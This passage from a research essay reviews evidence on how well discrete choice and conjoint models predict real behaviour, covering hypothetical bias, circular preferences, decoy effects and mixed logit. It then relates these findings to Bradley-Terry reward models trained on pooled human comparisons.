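The BART model was fitted to data on real trips, but most conjoint studies rely on surveys, where people's stated choices can differ from the ones they would really make. This is called hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, defines the bias without specifying a direction because the direction differs between fields. People usually overstate what they would pay for a product, but in travel surveys they tend to understate what they would pay to save time.

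For consumer goods, the best estimate of the gap between what people say they would pay and what they would pay with real money comes from Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, which pooled 77 studies that had measured both. One way to measure what people would really pay is a lottery. Participants state the most they would pay for a product, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Anyone whose stated amount is at least as high as the drawn price must buy the product at that price. Participants do best to state their true maximum, because overstating it could make them pay more than the product is worth to them, and understating it could make them miss a purchase they wanted.

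When asked hypothetically, people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average. The bias was larger for more expensive products, for specialty goods (those people search for hardest before buying), and when the same people answered both the hypothetical and the real question.

In the studies they pooled, Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that the bias was about 10 percentage points higher for indirect methods, of which conjoint analysis is the most common, than for asking people directly what they would pay. Pricing textbooks nevertheless recommend conjoint analysis over direct questions, and one calls the results of direct questions "at best useless". Asking people to choose among realistic products doesn't remove the bias, so choice models fitted to their answers have it too.

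People overstate the price they would pay by 21 per cent on average, but the bias grows with the value of the product. Surveys therefore distort comparisons between cheap and expensive products, and dividing every stated price by 1.21 would not correct this. Estimates of the bias also vary widely. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) summarises other research on willingness to pay as finding median biases of between 25 and 300 per cent.

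### Conjoint surveys with real consequences

Marketing researchers responded by giving survey answers real consequences. Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, argued that more realistic studies should predict purchases better, and designed an experiment to test this. The respondent chooses among products as usual, but the researcher later draws one of the choices at random and makes it binding. Since any choice could become binding, the respondent has a reason to treat them all as real.

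This requires existing products, which is awkward when the study is about possible new products. Ding later proposed a variant that needs only one real product. The researcher uses the respondent's choices to estimate what that product is worth to them, then enters the estimate in a price lottery like the one above.

*Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025) pooled 134 results from 34 articles, with 12,980 participants. Giving choices real consequences raised the hit rate, the share of choices that the model predicts correctly, by 12 per cent. If this is a relative gain, a hit rate of 50 per cent would rise to 56 per cent. The gain was larger for services and durable goods than for goods that people use up quickly, and it grew with the chance that a choice would become binding. According to Schramm, companies rarely use the method, partly because they have been unsure that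 it works.

A gain of this size suggests that hypothetical answers contain much of the information about which option a person will pick. Respondents seem more prone to exaggerate how much they would spend than to misreport which product they like best. That is encouraging for preference learning, where raters also judge without consequences and the developer mainly needs to know which response is better.

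Haghani and colleagues sorted tests of hypothetical bias by how realistic their benchmarks were. Most of them, 39, used another laboratory or survey experiment with some real consequences. Seven used experiments in realistic field settings, and 16 used real choices that people reported themselves or knew researchers were recording. Only seven used behaviour that researchers observed without influencing it.

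Wlömert and Eggers (2016), in *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis*, surveyed people about a new service before its launch and contacted them again five months after it. Giving the survey choices real consequences improved on the standard survey's predictions, and so did asking after each choice whether the respondent would actually buy the option they had just picked. Using both changes together did not improve the predictions further, but it gave the most realistic estimates of what people would pay.

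### Predicting individual health decisions

Health economists use the same kind of survey, under the name discrete choice experiment, to predict whether patients will accept a test or treatment. Medical records can then show what each patient did. Quaife and colleagues searched 6,383 bibliographic records for studies that had compared such predictions with real decisions. They found eight, six of which reported enough detail to pool.

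They described the accuracy of the predictions with three measures borrowed from medical testing:

- Sensitivity is the share of people who accepted the treatment whom the model had predicted would accept. The pooled figure was 88 per cent.
- Specificity is the share of people who declined whom the model had predicted would decline. This was 34 per cent, so the models wrongly expected about two-thirds of the people who declined to accept.
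- AUC, short for area under the curve, combines the two. If we pick one person who accepted and one who declined, it is roughly the chance that the model rates the first as more likely to accept. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The pooled figure was 0.60.

High sensitivity is easy to achieve when most people accept, because a model that always predicts acceptance has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero. Across the six studies, the predictions were correct for 636 of 844 decisions, or 75 per cent. People accepted in 638 of those decisions, so always predicting acceptance would have been correct for two more decisions.

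The table makes the same comparison within each study, using the counts Quaife and colleagues give. The last column shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer in that study.

| Decision | Number of decisions | Predicted uptake | Actual uptake | Correct predictions | Commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for sleep apnoea | 100 | 76% | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| Hepatitis B vaccine for a newborn | 247 | 91% | 84% | 80% | 84% |
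| Treatment for latent tuberculosis | 204 | 87% | 75% | 82% | 75% |
| Lifestyle programme for diabetes | 54 | 83% | 76% | 74% | 76% |
| Chlamydia screening | 111 | 81% | 96% | 81% | 96% |
| Health check at a pharmacy | 128 | 69% | 27% | 52% | 73% |

The model beat this baseline only for tuberculosis. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planner would not know the more common answer in advance. For example, a planner who guessed that most people would accept a pharmacy health check would have been badly wrong, as the model was.

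The predictions were still informative. Of the people the models predicted would decline, 49 per cent did, while 19 per cent of those predicted to accept also declined. The pharmacy study inflates both figures because it had many refusals, but without it they are 34 and 13 per cent, still a clear difference. A clinic could use such a model to decide whom to telephone with a reminder, even though it would be wrong about most of the people it predicted would decline.

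A second review, *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025), reached a more favourable result. It found 14 studies and pooled ten of them. Sensitivity was almost the same as in the first review, at 89 per cent, but specificity was higher, at 52 per cent, as was the AUC, at 0.81. Quaife co-wrote both reviews, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the difference.

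The improvement is partly due to new evidence, since the first search ended in August 2015 and the second in July 2024. Zhang and colleagues also found higher specificity in studies carried out in clinics, and in studies whose models let people differ in their tastes, in how randomly they chose and in how attractive they found declining. If the newer studies used such models more often, that would explain some of the improvement.

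Chance may also explain some of the difference. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for specificity overlap, at 23 to 46 per cent in the first review and 32 to 72 per cent in the second. The intervals for the AUC do not overlap, but each AUC comes from a curve that the reviewers drew through the results of a handful of studies, and a few more studies can change its shape. Results also varied widely between the studies in the second review. Zhang and colleagues attribute at least 95 per cent of the variation in both sensitivity and specificity to real differences between studies rather than to chance, so an AUC of 0.81 is a poor guide to the accuracy of the next study.

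### Group shares and individual choices

McFadden's team predicted how many people would take the train, while the health reviews measured how often models correctly predicted each person's choice. Predicting a total is easier because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the six health studies combined, the models predicted that 700 people would accept and 638 did, an error of 7 percentage points in overall uptake. But the models were wrong about 208 people, or 25 per cent. They predicted that 135 people would accept who declined, and that 73 would decline who accepted, so most of these errors cancelled in the total.

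The BART model was also limited in predicting individuals' choices. It correctly predicted how 68 per cent of the 771 workers travelled, even though Train had fitted it to those same workers. Guessing that everyone drove alone would have been right for 56 per cent.

Errors cancel out only if they are fairly balanced, and in single studies they often were not. In the pharmacy study, the model wrongly predicted acceptance for 58 people and refusal for only four, so it overestimated uptake by 42 percentage points. For chlamydia screening, the model wrongly predicted refusal for 19 people and acceptance for only two, so it underestimated uptake. Quaife and colleagues suggest that people may not want to admit in a survey that they would take such a test.

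### Familiar and new options

Accuracy also depends on whether an option is familiar or new. The full BART forecast was off by 0.6 percentage points for sharing a car and 1.4 points for taking the bus, but by almost 7 points for walking to BART, which only 0.6 per cent of workers chose. A model can value a new option correctly only if it measures the attributes that matter to people and people weigh them as they did before. Nobody had walked to a BART station when Train's 771 workers answered the survey, so the model could not be fitted to choices that reflected what people disliked about doing so.

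*The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening*, a recent German study, used a choice model to predict uptake of a bowel examination that the national screening programme does not offer. The predictions agreed well with what respondents said they intended to do, but both were far above the actual uptake of bowel cancer screening in Germany. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate, since both come from survey answers and can overstate uptake in the same way. The study recommends using its model to predict relative differences in uptake between types of screening, not the absolute level.

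Hypothetical bias is not always larger for new products. Schmidt and Bijmolt expected it to be larger for innovations because people are less sure what an unfamiliar product is worth to them, but they do not report innovation as a significant factor. Their result concerns the price people would pay in an experiment, often for something they could buy on the spot, whereas taking up a new service also requires people to hear about it, remember it and change a habit. Forecasters can correct for some of this by calibrating survey results against market data if similar products are already on sale.

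### Missing evidence

If researchers tend to publish successful predictions more often than failed ones, a review's pooled accuracy will be too high. Quaife and colleagues used a standard check for this, which looks for a systematic difference between the results of small and large studies, because disappointing small studies are the easiest to leave unpublished. They found no sign of this bias, but warned that the check has little power with so few studies.

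Quaife and colleagues judged all but two of the studies to be at substantial risk of bias from losing track of respondents. Researchers could compare predictions with behaviour for only 26 per cent of respondents in the diabetes study and 27 per cent in the vaccination study. If people who accepted a treatment were easier to trace than people who declined it, the models would look more accurate than they were.

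The evidence on prices is stronger. Schmidt and Bijmolt searched for unpublished work, which supplied 22 of their 117 original results, and results were similar in small and large studies. Selective publication is also less of a concern, since a paper about hypothetical bias is publishable whether the bias is large or small. They excluded two extreme results, including one from a study where people said they would pay an average of $109 but actually paid $12. Excluding them is reasonable when estimating the typical bias, but a company that relies on a single survey can't be sure its survey is typical.

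Commercial forecasts are the largest gap in the evidence. Companies have commissioned thousands of conjoint studies and have little reason to publish the ones that forecast badly. Many forecasts also can't be checked, because a company that expects poor sales doesn't launch the product. Published successes, such as hotels that guests liked, therefore don't show whether guests would have liked the rejected designs more.

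People retell the BART story because the published numbers match so well, which is a similar kind of selection. Webber remarks that, as far as he knew, few later forecasts for new railways in other cities came close to the actual number of riders, even though McFadden's models were freely available. The planners may not have used those models, so the poor forecasts are not evidence against choice modelling, but they do leave BART as a single case.

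### How much accuracy a defender can claim

Defenders of preference learning should drop the comparison of 6.3 with 6.2 per cent and make the more defensible claim that models fitted to inconsistent choices contain real information about later behaviour. These models can forecast the shares of familiar options to within a few percentage points when the inputs are good. Surveys overstate the prices people will pay by about a fifth on average, but they still give a fair idea of which product a person prefers. For individual yes-or-no decisions, an AUC between 0.6 and 0.8 is well short of reliable prediction, and a model in that range may do no better than always guessing the most common answer.

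People walked to BART far less than predicted because the model omitted something that mattered to them, and pharmacy customers declined a health check that their survey answers suggested they would accept. Random variation in individual choices would not have produced such one-sided errors, so inconsistency was not the main source of the failures. This supports the defender's claim that inconsistency alone need not ruin a model, but it also shows that a model can handle inconsistency and still be badly wrong.

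Choice models are weak at predicting what one particular person will do, but this matters less for reward models because developers usually pool the judgements of many raters. Predicting how people will respond to new options matters more, because a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen. It can go wrong in the way Train's model did if those responses differ from the old ones in some respect that it has not learned to measure. Train could find his error by asking commuters how they had travelled. A developer who checks a reward model only against further ratings may not find such an error. In the German screening study, predictions matched people's stated intentions but not their behaviour.

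## Which inconsistencies can a choice model absorb, and which distort it?

The Bradley-Terry and logit models allow for one kind of inconsistency, in which the chance of a reversal depends only on the gap in value between the options. Any other pattern of inconsistency is either missing from the fitted model or changes the options' scores, and an analyst may mistake that change for a fact about what people value.

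### Random reversals

Researchers measure random reversals by asking the same people the same questions twice. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, did this with a survey about wind farms in central Germany. They also reviewed three earlier studies from health economics.

| Subject of the survey | Time between rounds | Options per question | Choices repeated |
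|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for knee injuries | 2 weeks | 2 | 86% |
| Social care for older people | 11 to 60 days | 2 | 82% |
| Arthritis medicines | 4 months | 2 | 76% and 87% |
| Wind farms | 11 months | 3 | 59% |

Stable but noisy choosers would produce roughly these rates. Someone who picks their favourite 90 per cent of the time gives the same answer twice in 82 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The wind-farm choices had three options, so a person who guessed would repeat only a third of them. The lower wind-farm figure corresponds to picking the favourite about 75 per cent of the time, if the other choices divide equally between the two remaining options. Some respondents may also have changed their minds in eleven months.

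Reversals like these average out. If people's true rate of choosing an option is 90 per cent, chance commonly moves the observed rate by 3 percentage points in a sample of 100 answers, and by 0.3 points in a sample of 10,000. In the knee study, only 22 per cent of respondents repeated all twelve of their choices after two weeks, yet models fitted to the different rounds gave similar estimates. In the wind-farm study, however, the estimated weights differed between rounds even after Liebe and colleagues allowed for a change in the amount of noise, although the amounts people would pay differed significantly for only one attribute.

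More data reduces the chance error in a choice rate, but not the bias from careless answers. Suppose A is 1 point better than B on the Bradley-Terry scale and C is 3 points better than D. Attentive people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and C over D 95 per cent of the time. If they guess on a fifth of the questions, these rates fall to 68 and 86 per cent, and the fitted gaps fall to 0.78 and 1.83. The order is still right, but the larger gap is now 2.4 times the smaller one instead of three times.

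### Circular choices

Suppose people compare each pair of three items 100 times, and A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times and C beats A 60 times. Each item wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three get the same Bradley-Terry score and the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Larger samples with the same proportions would give the same scores. But an analyst who compared the fitted and observed rates would notice the problem, because a fit this poor would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 samples if the model were true.

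Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to get people to make circular choices. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble in the series had a slightly smaller prize and a slightly higher probability of winning than the one before. Students saw the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to notice the larger difference between the two extreme gambles and choose the one with the better chance.

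Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed this pattern returned for five weekly sessions, in which each chose 20 times between the two gambles in every pair. Tversky counted a student as preferring the gamble they chose more than half the time. By his test, five of the eight had significantly circular preferences.

The table shows part of one student's results, next to the predictions of a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all ten pairs.

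| Pair of prizes | Chose the bigger prize | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 or $4.75 | 75% | 48% |
| $4.75 or $4.50 | 85% | 56% |
| $4.50 or $4.25 | 80% | 48% |
| $4.25 or $4.00 | 85% | 49% |
| $5.00 or $4.00 | 15% | 51% |

Each gamble won between 37 and 43 of its 80 comparisons, so the fitted scores are almost equal. Such scores would fit someone nearly indifferent between the gambles, but this student had a clear preference in most pairs.

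In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober challenged the conclusion that people whose combined choices form a circle have circular preferences. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks A over B in 20 of 30 cases, B over C in 20 of 30, and C over A in 20 of 30, because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her preferences follow a consistent order on any given day, and the circle appears only when the student adds up the days.

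A mixture of consistent orders cannot produce every pattern, which makes the idea testable. If someone ranks A above B 90 per cent of the time and B above C 90 per cent of the time, both must hold at least 80 per cent of the time, so A must beat C at least that often. In general,

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

The student in the table broke six of the twenty conditions of this form, but by small margins that chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation for only one of Tversky's eight students. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only one student had statistically significant violations, in two of the sets.

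The mixture account could still be wrong even though the test did not reject it. The test correctly rejected 77 per cent of simulated alternatives, but Regenwetter and colleagues drew these at random from all the patterns the account excludes, and the test may miss mild circularity more often. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports later analyses that found strong evidence against the mixture account for three of the students in Tversky's experiment and about a quarter of the participants in four later experiments. Researchers also disagree about whether Tversky's result replicates. Ranyard and colleagues cite five studies that reproduced it, while *Risky decision making* lists three that did not.

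In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate circular choices caused by noise from those that reflect circular preferences. People take longer to decide when they are close to indifferent, which is also when noise is most likely to reverse their choice, so a circle caused by noise should usually contain at least one slow choice. In two existing data sets, 54 and 90 per cent of the circles contained only choices that were fast for the person making them. This is good evidence that some people have circular preferences, at least among gambles.

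The dispute matters less for the fitted scores, because a choice model gives the same scores whichever side is right. The 60-in-100 circle satisfies the mixture condition (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.8), and 300 consistent raters could produce it. If 80 raters hold each of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, and 20 hold each of the reverse orders CBA, ACB and BAC, then 180 of the 300 prefer A to B, 180 prefer B to C and 180 prefer C to A. A developer who pools these judgements and fits a single Bradley-Terry scale will get equal scores for the three items, even though every rater has a clear favourite.

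Preference cycles as strong as Tversky's are probably uncommon. He selected the students and spaced the gambles to produce such cycles, and said he was not testing whether preferences are transitive in general. When he doubled the steps in probability between gambles, the number of students who met his criterion fell from 13 to 6 out of 36.

### Effects of the other options

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu objected that the choice axiom fails when two options are nearly the same. He gave the example of a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, then added the same symphony under another conductor as a third option. Transport researchers restated the example using buses.

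Suppose half of a city's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* explains that the car should keep its half and each bus should get a quarter, because drivers have no reason to switch. But the logit model gives all three options equal values and predicts a third for each, which means a third of drivers would switch to a bus. The model makes this error because it gives each bus an independent random term, even though a commuter who dislikes one bus will dislike the other.

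A logit model can also fit such data perfectly and still give misleading estimates. If 50 per cent of commuters choose the car and 25 per cent choose each bus, the model fits these shares with a value for the car 0.69 points above that of either bus. If the company then withdraws the red bus, the model predicts that 67 per cent of commuters will drive, when in fact 50 per cent will. The car's estimated value was too high because the two buses had split the bus passengers between them. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to separate pairs would correctly give all three options equal scores, but it would still mispredict the choice among all three.

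In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an inferior product can increase the share of a similar but better one. For example, if a cheap, basic camera and an expensive, good one each attract half of buyers, a shop might add a third camera that costs as much as the good one but takes worse pictures. Hardly anyone buys this third camera, called a decoy, but the good camera's share might rise from 50 to 60 per cent. Correlated random terms can explain the bus example, but no random utility model with fixed values can explain the decoy effect, because in these models adding an option cannot make a buyer switch from one existing option to another.

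Researchers dispute how much decoys matter outside the laboratory. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in 2014 that the decoy effect appears mainly when people see products described in rows of numbers, and largely disappears when they see pictures or try the products. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires buyers to notice which product beats the decoy and to have no strong preference beforehand. Conjoint surveys usually present products as tables of attributes, so the effect may be a bigger problem for them than for predicting what people buy in a shop.

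The available options also affect how noisy choices are. When one option is dominant, meaning at least as good as the others on every attribute, people choose it more reliably than its lead in value would suggest. An example is a $99 hotel room offered alongside an otherwise identical $100 one. *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2017) shows that such questions can bias a model's estimates, mainly by changing the scale. They are easy to include by accident. With three options and three attributes at three levels each, 89 per cent of all possible questions contain a dominant option.

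### Ignored features and rules of thumb

Many respondents simplify their task. Rezaei and Patterson (2015), in *Detecting, Non-Transitive, Inconsistent Responses in Discrete Choice Experiments*, describe people who decide on a single attribute, such as always taking the cheapest option, and people who always choose the same label, such as the train. Their choices can be perfectly consistent, and a utility function can represent someone who always takes the cheapest option by giving price an overwhelming weight.

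A choice model is distorted when it averages people who ignore an attribute with people who value it. Suppose half of a hotel's guests would pay up to $30 for breakfast, and the other half ignore breakfast and take the cheaper room. A researcher offers breakfast to equal numbers of guests at $10, $20 and $40. Half accept at each of the two lower prices, and nobody accepts at $40. A logit model with a single value for breakfast and a single weight for price predicts acceptance rates of 61, 34 and 5 per cent. It implies that breakfast is worth $14, which is not true of any guest. The hotel could raise its charge from $10 to $20 without losing any breakfast customers, but the model predicts that it would lose almost half of them.

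Tversky's students ignored a feature only when the difference was small. An employer might do the same by choosing the applicant with the higher intelligence score, unless the two scores are within 3 points of each other, in which case the employer chooses the more experienced applicant. The rule is sensible if the scores are unreliable, but it can lead to circular choices. Suppose applicant B scores 2 points higher than A, and C scores 2 points higher than B, but A has the most experience and C the least. The employer would choose A over B and B over C on experience, but C over A on intelligence, because their scores differ by 4 points. In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants. When one student saw that his own choices were circular, he said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After Tversky explained the rule, the student called it a reasonable way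 to choose.

If people follow this rule, the estimated weight of intelligence depends on which applicants the survey compares. Intelligence looks unimportant when their scores are similar and decisive when their scores are very different, so a model fitted to one kind of survey will do badly on the other.

Choices alone may not show whether someone is using a shortcut. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, asked people to think aloud while they answered a health survey. Some seemed to be ignoring most attributes, but their comments showed they cared so much about particular attributes that nothing else on offer could compensate. They were not trying to make the task easier. A model that gives those attributes very large weights is correct for these people.

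### Errors linked to a feature

Ryan and colleagues also found that respondents assumed more expensive medical tests would be of higher quality, which changes the estimated weight of cost. Suppose each extra dollar really lowers a test's value by 0.02 points and each day of waiting lowers it by 0.1, so people would pay $5 to avoid a day's wait. If each extra dollar also adds 0.01 points because people expect a better test, the estimated loss per dollar is only 0.01 points, and avoiding a day's wait appears to be worth $10. Analysts divide by the weight of cost to express values in money, so this assumption would double the estimated dollar value of everything else in the survey.

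A bigger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise, because an assumption that most respondents share pushes the estimate in the same direction every time.

Survey design can create a similar error without any mistake by respondents. Louviere and Lancsar (2009), in *Choice experiments in health*, warn about designs that save on questions by assuming that each attribute contributes separately to value. Suppose a hotel survey uses only four rooms:

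- $150 with breakfast and a pool
- $150 with neither
- $100 with breakfast but no pool
- $100 with a pool but no breakfast

If guests expect breakfast only in an expensive room, the two rooms that meet this expectation are also the two with pools, so the model will attribute their popularity to the pool. With these four rooms, no amount of data can separate the two explanations. Louviere and Lancsar recommend larger designs that can also estimate the effects of pairs of attributes.

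When raters who compare AI outputs share a bias, it can distort a choice model without worsening the model's fit. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point more than a wrong one, measured in log-odds, and raters add 0.8 points for confident wording, although it makes the answer no better. A correct but hesitant answer then beats a wrong but confident one only 55 per cent of the time, instead of the 73 per cent expected without the bias. A Bradley-Terry model with a score for each feature would fit these choices perfectly, imply no circular preferences, and correctly predict the choices of new raters with the same habit, but it would overvalue confident wording.

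### Discarding "irrational" respondents

One way to handle inconsistency is to remove the people who show it. Health economists often include a dominance test, a question in which one option is better in every respect, and treat anyone who picks the worse option as irrational or inattentive. In *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018) examined 112 health surveys published in 2015. Twenty-eight used a dominance test, and in 46 per cent of these, researchers excluded people based on the result.

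Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, had already argued against this practice. They argued that researchers often label answers "irrational" when there is a reason behind them, though they did not claim that every answer is rational. Deleting these answers may remove valid preferences, make the sample less representative and leave less data for estimating the model. The think-aloud study supported their argument. Standard tests classified some people as irrational although their comments showed sensible reasoning, often based on information they had inferred because the survey did not state it. For example, someone who picks the more expensive of two apparently identical options fails a dominance test, but may expect the more expensive one to be better.

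A random utility model also predicts that some people will fail by choosing the worse option. If the better option scores 2 points higher, the model predicts that 12 per cent of people will fail. Tervonen and colleagues calculated the expected failure rate for the surveys whose researchers sent them the details. In all but two of the questions they analysed, no more people failed than the model predicted, and in about half, significantly fewer did.

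That comparison is somewhat lenient. People find dominance easy to spot, so an ordinary logit model tends to predict too many failures, and a survey could have more careless respondents than it should and still pass. In most of the surveys, though, under 10 per cent of people failed, and all ten studies that checked found that excluding those who failed did not affect the model. Exclusion matters more if failure is concentrated in a particular group. Tervonen and colleagues suggest that people who struggle with numbers or health information may fail more often, and a hospital planning a service for all its patients needs to know what those people want too.

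Rezaei and Patterson provide the best evidence that inconsistent answers can distort a choice model. They use a method that detects contradictions between a respondent's answers. In their example, a respondent accepts a two-level loss on one attribute for a one-level gain on another, but later refuses a one-level loss on the first for a two-level gain on the second. Across three surveys, they found that inconsistent choices were common, especially in the more complex surveys, and significantly affected the estimated importance of the attributes. Excluding these choices improved the models' fit.

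Better fit is weak support for deletion, however, because removing answers that disagree with the rest improves the fit whether or not they were mistakes. Deletion also stretches the scale. If A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, the gap between them is 0.85. If an analyst deletes ten of the 30 reversals as errors, A wins 70 of 90 and the gap grows to 1.25, although nobody's preferences have changed. A strict test that excluded everyone who failed to repeat all their answers would also have removed 78 per cent of respondents in the knee study.

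### The general rule

A choice model can absorb an inconsistency if the chance of a reversal depends only on the gap in value between the options. If that chance also depends on a feature of the options, on what else is available or on who is choosing, the dependence will usually distort a single set of fitted scores unless the model represents it. Econometricians and marketers have developed models for several of these cases.

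The rule concerns whether the scores measure value, and a forecaster does not always need them to. Patients who infer quality from price in a survey may do the same in a clinic. If they do, a model that includes this inference will predict their choices better than one that corrects for it. The correction is needed when someone wants to know which test is better for the patients, or when the clinic starts to publish the quality of each test.

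The analyst also can't use the rule to identify which kind of inconsistency is present. Analysts can detect circular choices by comparing fitted rates with observed ones, and effects of the other options by varying the set on offer. An error linked to a feature may be undetectable from the choices alone. Ryan and colleagues found one by listening to people explain their answers, and a developer could find raters' bias towards confident answers by checking which answers were correct.

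## How were the models repaired, and have AI reward models adopted the repairs?

Econometricians and marketers repaired the logit model by adding what it left out, such as differences between people or similarities between options. Each repair needs more data and makes its own assumptions. AI researchers have proposed counterparts to several of these repairs, mostly since 2023, but standard practice has changed little. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar wrote in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* in February 2026 that fitting a Bradley-Terry model was still the dominant approach.

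### Differences between people

A basic logit model gives everyone the same weights for price, travel time and so on. In a mixed logit model the weights vary from person to person, and an option's predicted share is its logit probability averaged over the population:

P(option 1) = average over people of [exp(v1) / (exp(v1) + exp(v2) + … + exp(vn))]

Each person's weights determine their values v1 to vn. Analysts cannot observe the weights, so they assume a shape for how the weights are distributed across people, often a normal curve, and estimate its centre and spread.

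Suppose half of a city's commuters choose the car over the bus 90 per cent of the time, and the other half choose the bus 90 per cent of the time. The city then opens a train line that everyone finds as attractive as the bus. A basic logit model, fitted to the even split between car and bus, gives all three options the same value and predicts a third of trips for each. A mixed logit model applies the logit formula to each half separately. The car's share falls from 90 to 82 per cent in the first half and from 10 to 5 per cent in the second, so it keeps 44 per cent overall, and the bus and the train get 28 per cent each. The train takes most of its passengers from the bus, even though IIA holds for each individual commuter.

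When the population consists of a few groups, as here, the model is called a latent class model. The analyst chooses the number of groups and estimates each group's size and weights. Hierarchical Bayes, which became a standard method in commercial conjoint analysis, estimates weights for every respondent. It combines a person's answers with the distribution for the population, relying more on the population when the person has answered few questions. If a guest's answers suggest breakfast is worth $40 to them, the population average is $20, and the two figures are equally reliable, the estimate is $30.

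These models need several choices from each person, because otherwise people with firm but different tastes can look the same as people who waver. The assumed distribution of tastes can also be wrong. If the weight on price follows a normal distribution with a mean of −0.04 per dollar and a standard deviation of 0.04, the model implies that 16 per cent of people would rather pay more.

*Functional effects models* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2025) addresses another limitation of mixed logit models, which can learn the tastes of people in the data but have to use the population average for anyone else. The paper uses machine learning to predict each person's weights from characteristics such as age and income. The model can then estimate the tastes of new people, provided that those characteristics explain the differences in taste.

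In 2000, McFadden and Kenneth Train proved a theorem that helps explain why mixed logit is popular. Under mild conditions, a mixed logit model can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired. The theorem does not show which distribution of weights to use, or whether the data are rich enough to find it. It also covers only random utility models, so it does not extend to the decoy effect. And since different mixtures of people can produce the same choice probabilities, a model that closely approximates those probabilities may still be wrong about what people value.

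### Disagreement in pooled comparisons

AI developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single set of scores. Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But if raters compare each pair 100 times, the Bradley-Terry model scores B highest, at 0.53, with A at 0 and C at −0.99.

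| Pair | Raters' preference | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% choose A | 37% choose A |
| A or C | 55% choose A | 73% choose A |
| B or C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

B comes first because it wins 145 of its 200 comparisons, while A wins 110. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the model ranks items by total wins. This gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this match holds for any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, and the day of the week could be another.

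B may well be the better answer here, since every rater puts it first or second, whereas 45 per cent put A last. But a developer who fits a Bradley-Terry model has adopted a particular voting rule, perhaps without knowing it, and raters can manipulate that rule. If the other 55 per cent falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first.

The comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that 80 per cent of users have high incomes, and that reading about the grant loses each of them 1 point of value but gives each low-income student 20. Mentioning the grant then adds 3.2 points per user on average,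 but 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving it out. The comparisons would be identical if low-income students gained only 1 point, when leaving it out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

Noise in each rater's choices does not solve this once the choices are pooled. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time, two raters may both value A 0.41 points more than B. Or one may value A 6.9 points more and the other 1.4 points less, an average lead of almost 2.8 points. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that, because of cases like this, any method can be wrong about the average by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited comparisons from just two types of rater. Knowing who made each choice would help, since in the second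 case one rater would almost always choose A and the other would usually choose B. Econometricians and marketers generally keep this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that AI developers combine annotators' data anonymously, which rules out mixed logit and hierarchical Bayes in their usual forms.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, when the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions are wrong, fitting the model gives the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Pairs that raters compare more often count for more, so the scores depend on the developer's choice of comparisons as well as on people's preferences. In the example, even with preferences unchanged, A overtakes B if raters compare those two more than 450 times for every 100 comparisons of each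 of the other pairs.

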